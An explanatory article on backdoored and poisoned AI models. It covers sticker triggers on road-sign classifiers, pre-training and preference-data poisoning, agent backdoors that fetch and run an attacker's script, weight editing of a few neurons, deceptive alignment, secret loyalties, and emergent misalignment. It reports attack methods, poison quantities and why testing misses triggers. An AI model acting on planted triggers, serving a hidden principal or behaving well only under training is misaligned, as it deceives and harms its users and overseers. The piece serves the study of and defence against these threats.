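# Backdoored and Poisoned AI Models: Security Compromise or Misalignment?

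## What is a backdoored or poisoned model?

A backdoored model behaves as its developers expect on nearly every input, but does something an attacker chose when a particular feature or situation is present. A poisoned model is one whose training data someone corrupted to change its behaviour. Poisoning is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but there are other ways, and poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor. Research on these models began in computer security, with spam filters and image classifiers. Researchers who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend have since taken up the subject using different terms, and much of the disagreement about these models is over which terms fit.

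### How a language model gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. Developers choose the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect) in advance, and the weights store what the network learns. A large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, has billions of weights.

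Training is a search for good weights. Given example inputs $x_i$ and the outputs $z_i$ that somebody wants for them, the training algorithm looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted one. In practice the algorithm settles for an approximate answer, which it reaches by nudging the weights a little at a time. Nothing in the formula records where a pair of input and output came from. An example that an attacker slipped in pulls on the weights just as an honest one does.

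For a language model, this search runs in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates them with InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The first stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of internet text. The resulting model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller and better set of examples, in this case high-quality answers to the kinds of request an assistant receives. In the last stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates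 highly through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score. Developers of later models have added reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark, such as programming problems.

Pre-training needs so much text that nobody reads it all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Later stages use far less data, but it often comes from many contributors, and the company that fine-tunes a model is frequently not the one that pre-trained it. So an outsider or a supplier might interfere at several points.

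### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a certain input or situation, called the trigger. Older papers use the term "trojan" for a backdoor, by analogy with software that conceals a malicious function.

Some poisoning has no trigger and changes a model's behaviour across its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example in which attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat the words as signs of spam, and blocked so much legitimate mail that it became useless. The taxonomy calls this availability poisoning, since the victim loses the use of the system, and notes that the damage usually shows up in standard performance figures. Targeted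 poisoning falls between this and a backdoor. The attacker wants the wrong answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular file, and adds nothing to them. A backdoor attack, by contrast, requires influence over both the training and the inputs to the finished model.

A model can also have a backdoor without any poisoned data, because an attacker who holds the weights can alter some of them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, describes several methods of this sort. In one of them, the trigger was a topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular word or phrase. For images, the programme's test teams used coloured shapes, shapes that worked only in one position or on one class of object, and a colour tint over the whole picture.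 For text, they used odd words and common idioms, and found that a strange phrase is easier to notice, while an ordinary one will sometimes appear in the input of a user who doesn't know it is a trigger.

The hidden behaviour can vary just as much. The programme built one set of language models that would answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. Some of the advertisements did not appear in the fine-tuning examples.

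### A road sign with a sticker on it

The standard example of a backdoored model is an image classifier, which is much simpler than a chatbot. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who lacks the computing power to train a classifier, so she sends the architecture to a contractor, who returns a set of weights. Because she does not wholly trust the contractor, she tests the classifier on labelled images she has kept back and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a threshold. A dishonest contractor therefore needs weights that do well on images the contractor has never seen, but give a wrong answer of the contractor's choice on any image that carries the trigger.

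One could meet both requirements by building two networks, one to do the job and another to look for the trigger and overrule the first, but the customer would notice the extra network. Gu and colleagues tested whether a single network of the specified design could learn both functions, and found that poisoned data was enough to teach it. They took a standard system that finds and classifies signs in photographs from a car, and a set of 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To the training set they added copies of images with a small sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, superimposed on the sign, and they labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network as usual. Under the loss function, "speed limit" is now the right answer for a stop sign with a sticker, so the network learns that rule along with the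 others.

They repeated this with three stickers. The figures below are percentages.

| Network | Clean images read correctly, average | Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | Stickered stop signs read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The columns on clean images and the last column correspond to the two measures that nearly all later work reports. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the attacker's output on an input that carries the trigger:

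$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[F(x) = t \;\big|\; x \text{ carries the trigger}\big]$$

with $t$ standing for the output the attacker wants. Researchers estimate it as the share of triggered test inputs on which the attack works, so the yellow-square network has an attack success rate of 90.3%. An effective and inconspicuous backdoor scores high on both measures at once. For a language model the definition needs one more decision, because somebody has to settle which of the endless possible replies count as the attacker's output.

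An attack success rate means little unless we know how a clean model performs on the same inputs. In a variant of the experiment, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square sticker as the trigger for any wrong label. The sticker alone lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. The backdoor plainly caused most of the effect, but a few points of any attack success rate may only reflect the difficulty of reading a sign with something stuck to it.

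They also tested the backdoor outdoors. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a backdoor trained with stickers pasted into images can also work with a physical sticker, but not how reliably.

Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone downloads the corrupted network and adapts it to a new task. They retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish road signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way. The backdoor had partly survived, but the attacker could now only make the network less accurate, not choose its answer.

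### Why ordinary testing misses it

The customer's check fails for a dull reason. Her test images contain no stickers, so the part of the network's behaviour that matters never comes up. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the test inputs happened to carry the trigger. The accuracy she measures would be

$$A = (1-q)\,C + q\,T$$

where $C$ is the accuracy on clean inputs and $T$ the accuracy on triggered ones. If $q$ is zero, $T$ drops out of the sum, and a larger test set does nothing to bring it back. Even if one image in a thousand had the yellow square by chance, the backdoor would lower the measured figure by only about 0.08 of a percentage point, far less than the ordinary variation between one honest network and another. Attackers have every reason to keep $q$ near zero, and choosing a trigger that is rare in normal use does that for them.

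The threshold doesn't help much either, because the customer has to set it without knowing what accuracy an honest contractor would have achieved. Gu and colleagues suggest that she could base it on, among other things, a simpler model she trains herself, but that model will usually be less accurate. In the table, they fairly call the backdoored networks' average accuracies comparable to the honest network's, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three backdoored networks, by twelve points with the bomb trigger. A customer who had an honest network for comparison and checked each class separately would have had grounds for suspicion. Such a clue isn't guaranteed, since in the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, one backdoored network made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the honest one did.

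Even when a tester finds a strange failure, it takes work to identify the cause. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a backdoor or may simply be badly trained, and such false alarms troubled their programme throughout. Backdoors can also be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that an untampered network gets them wrong. Here the attacker exploits a weakness in the finished network without interfering with its training. A patch that reliably fools a classifier could therefore be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example. Language models are also hard to test because they have so many possible inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

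### Compromise, misalignment and deceptive alignment

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by the property that the attacker damages. The spam-filter attack damaged availability, which means that legitimate users can get at a system and rely on it. Confidentiality, which Vassilev and colleagues discuss as privacy, concerns information that should not leak. The road-sign attack damaged integrity. In everyday security usage, a file or program has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. Vassilev and colleagues instead define integrity violations of AI systems by their results, as attacks that force a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. They class backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation. From here on, a compromised model is one that someone has altered without the authority to do so. This describes the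 model's history, so it can be true of a model that never misbehaves because its trigger never arrives.

Alignment researchers call a model misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its developers or legitimate users intend, whatever the cause. Most of the cases that worry them involve no intruder. For example, if human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter users at the expense of the truth, even though everyone involved in the training was authorized to do what they did. A classifier that misreads a sign because of mud on the camera is inaccurate but not misaligned, because it has no disposition to act against anyone's intentions.

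Deceptive alignment is a narrower idea, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which discusses learned models that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search for ways to achieve some objective. The paper introduces the problem of inner alignment, roughly whether the objective a model picks up matches the one its training rewarded, and examines the conditions under which deceptive alignment could develop.

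Suppose training leaves a model with a goal that differs from the training objective. Training changes whatever scores badly, so a model that pursued its goal openly would probably lose it. If the model represents its own situation well enough to take this into account, and its goal extends beyond the present task, it can preserve the goal by scoring well until training ends. After that, it no longer has this reason to behave well.

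A deceptively aligned model would look much like the road-sign network to a tester, scoring well and then failing in conditions that the tests left out. The reasons for the good scores differ, though. The sign network has no aim that its accuracy on clean signs could serve; the contractor wanted that accuracy so that the weights would be accepted. A deceptively aligned model would have its own motive for scoring well, and its behaviour could change at a moment that no outsider had picked.

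## Who can plant a hidden behaviour, and how much data does it take?

The contractor in the road-sign example chose the training images, ran the training and handed over the finished weights. Few people have that much control over a large language model. An attacker usually controls only one part of the process and has to guess at the rest, so the danger depends on who can reach each part and how much they need to change.

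### Points of entry

Pre-training is the most exposed stage, because the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker doesn't need to know who will collect the text or how they will train on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public pre-training dataset. Developers filter what they collect, so a planted page may not end up in a model. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) cites work by Graf and colleagues showing that planted content can get into realistic pipelines for gathering web text.

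Developers choose their fine-tuning data and usually keep it private, so the general public can't tamper with it, but suppliers can. Souly and colleagues note that this data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that the practicality of this route is less studied. A company that builds on other people's work has more suppliers who could poison its model. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

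Human ratings come from a larger and more anonymous workforce. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonBench* that developers rely heavily on crowdsourced annotators, or on other companies' models, to compare answers, and usually can't trace how each comparison was made. A dishonest annotator can poison this data without writing anything, by marking the worse of two answers as the better one.

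An attacker can use the same ratings to corrupt the rewards in reinforcement learning, because the reward model learns from them. Rando and Tramèr attacked a language model this way in 2023. To tamper directly with the reward model, or with the software that marks programming tasks, an attacker would need a position inside the developer or at a firm that supplies it with tasks.

Editing a model's weights directly requires permission to write to the file. Inside a company, some engineers have that permission, and an intruder could get it by using an engineer's account. Outside, almost anyone could plant a behaviour this way, because people often run copies of open models that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model and then uploaded to a public site. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 demonstration in which the firm Mithril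 Security edited an open model to state one particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

A government has the same entry points as other attackers, but it could afford to try several at once. It could publish text in bulk, pay or pressure a contractor, recruit an employee, or break into the storage where a developer keeps its weights. Graf and colleagues examined computational propaganda, the automated spreading of political messages, as a means of web poisoning.

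In all the experiments below, the researchers added the poison themselves, so the results show how much poison is enough but not how hard it would be for an attacker to deliver it.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

Before 2025, research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a certain share of it, such as 0.1%. Suppose the training set has $N$ tokens and the average poisoned document has $L$. An attacker who needs a share $p$ has to place

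$$n = \frac{pN}{L}$$

documents, a number that grows in step with the training set. Since developers train larger models on more text, each new generation would be harder to poison than the last.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio of data to model size, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

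The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is not a very frightening behaviour, but researchers can measure it straight after pre-training, whereas many other backdoors only become measurable after fine-tuning. The measure was perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

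The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so we can calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would need under the old assumption and under the new finding. The last row uses the 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a very large model.

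| Training set | Documents needed at 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens | about 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since no model in this study was close to that size. If the pattern holds, larger training sets help the attacker, because they draw on more pages where someone could slip in a document, while the number of documents required stays about the same. Filtering also becomes harder. A filter that caught 99% of poisoned documents would still let 250 through if the attacker had posted 25,000.

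The number of poisoned documents needed is probably constant partly because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes how the model responds to it. Adding more clean documents therefore does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. In a follow-up with an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters, they found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates containing poison.

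In the follow-up, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensibly. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5-turbo. The planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests that the models would otherwise refuse. For Llama, the attack success rate depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. A developer therefore can't count on a large amount of clean data to cancel out a bad contractor's contribution.

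### What further training does to a backdoor

Clean training can weaken a backdoor. After teaching the 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch languages, Souly and colleagues continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from close to 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two 3,000 steps later. They sensibly drew no general rule from this. They also did not put their poisoned pre-trained models through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a commercial assistant receives.

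Hu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The poison made up 0.1% of this pre-training text and taught the models to issue a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server. They then turned the models into agents that act on a computer by issuing commands, using only clean data for fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

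They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of odd characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might turn up in an ordinary request from someone who works there. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

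| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Odd string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The backdoor survived, and it was strongest in the largest model. These figures measure whether the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates for road signs, where the network had one chance per image. If an agent issues the command with probability $r$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is $1-(1-r)^{32}$, which is already 93% when $r$ is 8%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for this attack, but the measure would be a poor guide to how consistently the model had adopted the behaviour.

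Models trained without poisoned data never issued the command, and the poisoned models issued it on at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. After pre-training, the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on standard tests.

Using less poisoned data made the attack much weaker. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts that contained the odd string, again counting 32 attempts per prompt. This was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse, so the exact figure means little. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters in the earlier study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but 250 documents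 are clearly not enough to plant every backdoor.

The content of the documents mattered as well as their number. Some poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, and others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system worked. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for the statements and 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while the statements teach something more like a belief, which that training never contradicts, but they didn't test this directly.

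Both of these triggers are pieces of text. *MetaBackdoor*, which Microsoft Research lists among its publications, states that existing backdoors in language models rely primarily on content. It studies positional encoding, the information a model receives about where each token sits in its input, as another basis for backdoors.

### Poisoned ratings

Most studies of poisoned preference data date from 2023 and 2024 and report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Fu and colleagues tested 21 models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. In one attack, they altered 3% of a public set of comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen brand or political subject when the user's message ended with a trigger, a common short question. In the other, they altered 5% of a second set to make the model less helpful, truthful,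 honest or obedient when the trigger appeared.

The measure for the first attack was how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the chosen subject, given the trigger, than a clean model did. Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. For Llama 2, the increase was 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 12 points in the 13-billion-parameter version. Because the results varied so much, a claim such as "3% is enough" can only apply to a particular model.

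Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect, meaning that the two fall on a straight line when one axis is logarithmic. They infer that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically, but that depends on the line continuing down to small amounts. The relation doesn't contradict the finding about fixed numbers of poisoned examples, because in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their number, so the relation can't show which of the two matters. Separating them requires varying the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did.

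The training method also affects how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Fu and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons. The older approach uses the comparisons to train a reward model, then trains the language model against it with reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a backdoor attack on DPO could succeed with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while attacks on PPO needed at least 4%. A likely reason is that under PPO the poison must first corrupt the reward model, which must then pass the corruption on to the language model, and the effect can fade in between. DPO has no such intermediate step. Both figures are shares of the data, and they may not carry over to a much larger dataset.

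### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker who can edit a model's weights may need very little data. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft described a method called Lazarus, which repurposes a few dormant neurons that have almost no influence on the model's output for normal inputs. The edited neurons respond to a trigger and make the model write a short command. In an agent model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example sessions. The edited model issued the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the ordinary sessions they checked.

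The paper's abstract calls two larger models "equally vulnerable", which somewhat overstates the results. For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51.0% with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. When a backdoored model was moved to an agent program that expected commands in a different format, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

The size of the edit limits how much the model can write but hardly limits the damage, because a command of six or seven tokens can fetch and run a script of any length, with whatever permissions the user has given the agent. Zeng and colleagues compare the result to giving the attacker a remote login as the user.

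Lazarus works only for someone who can change the weights before the model goes into use, such as a third party who supplies the checkpoint or an employee with write access. An attacker could also get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, which adds that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot use it. A developer who still has the original weights can compare them with the copy in use, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that AI agents can identify the anomalous edits.

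Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*) that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", though he thought the research warranted preparation. He has a point about the label, because an intruder who can rewrite a company's model files can probably do plenty of other harm, and security teams have long protected ordinary software against such intruders. But tampering is harder to spot in a model, where it appears as a few unusual numbers among billions, than in a program, whose instructions an engineer can read. The method also takes little expertise to find, since Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026.

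### Fixed responses and complicated goals

These experiments planted gibberish, a change of language, a brand name and a download command, each of which an attacker could describe in one sentence. None of them shows that an attacker could use as little data to plant a goal, which would have to guide different actions in different circumstances. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that a command that adapts to what the agent finds on the machine could be planted as durably as a fixed one.

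The fine-tuning experiment on harmful requests comes closest to a counterexample, because a model that complies with any such request after a trigger writes a different answer each time. But the model could already write those answers. Safety training had taught it to refuse, and the poisoned data only had to teach it when not to. A model might acquire a goal from similarly little data if the goal were close to something it could already do or imitate, and might need far more if it weren't. Neither possibility has been measured.

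Some attackers don't need to plant a complicated behaviour in the model. Lazarus and the agents of Hu and colleagues both keep the complicated part in a script on the attacker's server, where the attacker can rewrite it at any time, so a thief who wants passwords needs only a model that calls the script. An attacker who wanted a model to favour their interests over months of varied work, without a script, would need to plant more than that. The 2025 study's figure of 250 documents doesn't indicate how much data this would take.

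## When does a planted behaviour amount to a goal?

A model that served an attacker's interests through months of varied work would seem to have a goal. An agent that issues one download command when it meets a trigger would not, however much damage the command does. Many planted behaviours lie between these two, and people use the word "goal" loosely for most of them. The distinction matters to defenders because a fixed behaviour is predictable once discovered, while a model with a goal might do anything within its abilities that advances that goal.

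### How much the attacker leaves to the model

Planted behaviours differ in how much the attacker specifies and how much the model has to work out. At one extreme, the attacker plants a fixed output and the model has nothing to work out. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a model to answer one odd sentence by declaring its love for a particular politician. They chose both the sentence and the reply.

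A conditional habit fixes the kind of action and the condition that triggers it, but leaves the details open. For example, a coding assistant might put a security flaw in its code whenever the project belongs to a certain company. Every program is different, so the assistant has to invent a new flaw each time.

A general trait or persona leaves even more of the model's behaviour unspecified. A model with a hostile character might give one user dangerous medical advice and recommend a scam to another, though nobody trained it to do either. An attacker who plants a loyalty specifies only whose interests the model should serve, and the model chooses the means. A model loyal to a drug company might play down a side effect in one conversation and criticise a competitor's trial in the next.

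| Planted behaviour | What the attacker settles | What the model works out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | The trigger and the words | Nothing |
| Conditional habit | The condition and the kind of action | The details of each instance |
| Trait or persona | A character or attitude | How it shows in each situation |
| Loyalty | Whose interests to serve | Which actions would serve them, and often when to act |

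*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues, describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research group Forethought, also requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose. By that definition, xAI's Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, was secretly loyal only if someone intended it to be.

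Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. At the narrow end, the loyalty takes effect only on a trigger the attacker defined, and at the broad end, the model continuously assesses its situation for opportunities. Action-space breadth is how freely the model can choose what to do, from one action specified in advance to whatever it judges best for the principal.

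A planted behaviour can have broad activation and a small action space, or the reverse. A chatbot that ends every reply with a plug for one brand of soap activates very broadly but has a tiny action space, and it seems odd to credit it with a goal. A model that works honestly until it reads a code phrase, and then uses all its ingenuity to serve a foreign government, has narrow activation and a broad action space. It resembles a human spy who lives quietly for years until a phone call comes, and who clearly has a goal throughout. The freedom to choose actions therefore bears on whether a planted behaviour amounts to a goal, while activation breadth mostly affects how often the behaviour appears. Lamerton and Roger include a diagram, which they describe as simplified, that conflates these two dimensions by placing backdoors and secret loyalties on a single line, with one becoming the other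 as the behaviour activates more widely.

A loyal model might speak too well of its principal, obey the principal in cases where it would refuse anyone else, or work out what the principal wants and bring it about. Only the last form of loyalty requires the model to choose means to an end. Finding one form in an experiment does not show that the model has the others.

### Three tests

A goal here means an end around which behaviour is organised. Having one doesn't require consciousness or desire. Three tests can show whether a planted behaviour is organised this way. The behaviour should generalise to situations unlike those in the training data. The model should use different means to reach the same end. It should also adapt to obstacles, by trying another method when the usual one is unavailable or holding back when acting would defeat the purpose.

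The difference between a habit and a goal can be put more exactly. Let $s$ be the situation and $a(s)$ the action the model takes in it. A habit has the form

$$a(s) = a_0 \quad \text{whenever } s \text{ meets some condition}$$

whereas a model that pursues an end $E$ behaves approximately as if

$$a(s) = \arg\max_a \Pr(E \mid s, a)$$

that is, it takes whichever action makes $E$ most likely. In every situation where $a_0$ happens to be the best way to bring about $E$, the two formulas give the same action. A tester who sees only those situations can't tell them apart, no matter how many there are. Suppose someone has trained a purchasing assistant to recommend a certain supplier, and it does so in a thousand ordinary purchases. The informative case is one where a recommendation would hurt the supplier, perhaps because an auditor is about to review every contract the supplier has won. An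 assistant with a habit would recommend it anyway.

A further test of a planted loyalty is whether the model adjusts when its principal changes its mind. If a company favours a merger in spring and opposes it by autumn, a loyal model that learns of the change should switch sides, whereas a model with a planted opinion in favour of the merger would not. A loyal model therefore has to find out what its principal currently wants, which neither a backdoor nor an opinion requires.

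A model can pass these tests to different degrees, and its abilities limit how well it does. A weak model might fail the obstacle test only because it can't plan. Passing also doesn't show what process inside the model produced the behaviour, since a model could write itself a goal in plain words and then follow that note. But researchers can use the tests to compare experiments that otherwise have little in common.

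### A bad character from a narrow lesson

The best-known case of a small amount of training changing a model's general character is reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. On new requests, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do.

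The tuned model had also changed in ways unrelated to programming. The researchers repeatedly asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the replies. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The tuned model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. When the newer GPT-4.1 was tuned in the same way, about 50% of its answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

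They ran three controls: a model tuned on secure code, a model tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and a model tuned on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in a similar way. The researchers therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intention behind the answers. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting person is malicious, and training a model to do that seems to make it say other things a malicious character would say. Later work on the internal workings of these models fits this account. One group found a feature it called a "toxic persona", which the training strengthened and which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

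The control with the willing user is weaker evidence than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on that control's dataset did give misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. So the user's consent confined the misalignment to narrower circumstances rather than removing it.

Betley and colleagues mention that a model can be deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned only when a particular word appears in the user's message. Saxena (2026) reports figures from a similar experiment in the preprint *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice, and every request in the training data asked for the answer between two particular tags. He then asked the models general questions with and without the request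 for tags, and collected 400 answers for each condition.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the trigger | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 1.0% | 12.2% |

This fine-tuning included no good behaviour to contrast with the bad, yet the models still confined the bad behaviour to prompts containing the trigger. The separation was less clean for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the trigger and 16% of the time without it.

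Saxena also reworded the trigger. Two paraphrases gave 11.2% and 10.0%, about half the original wording's 21.8%. He concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, unlike classical backdoors, which break when a character changes. The evidence does not fully support this, because both paraphrases still named the same two tags. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents also shows that an ordinary backdoor can respond to a whole class of inputs.

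Dubiński and colleagues obtained a condition of this kind without choosing a trigger. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on the usual questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the models were told to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same instruction, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then answered a question about being bored on a road trip normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. The researchers say the models have "conditional personas".

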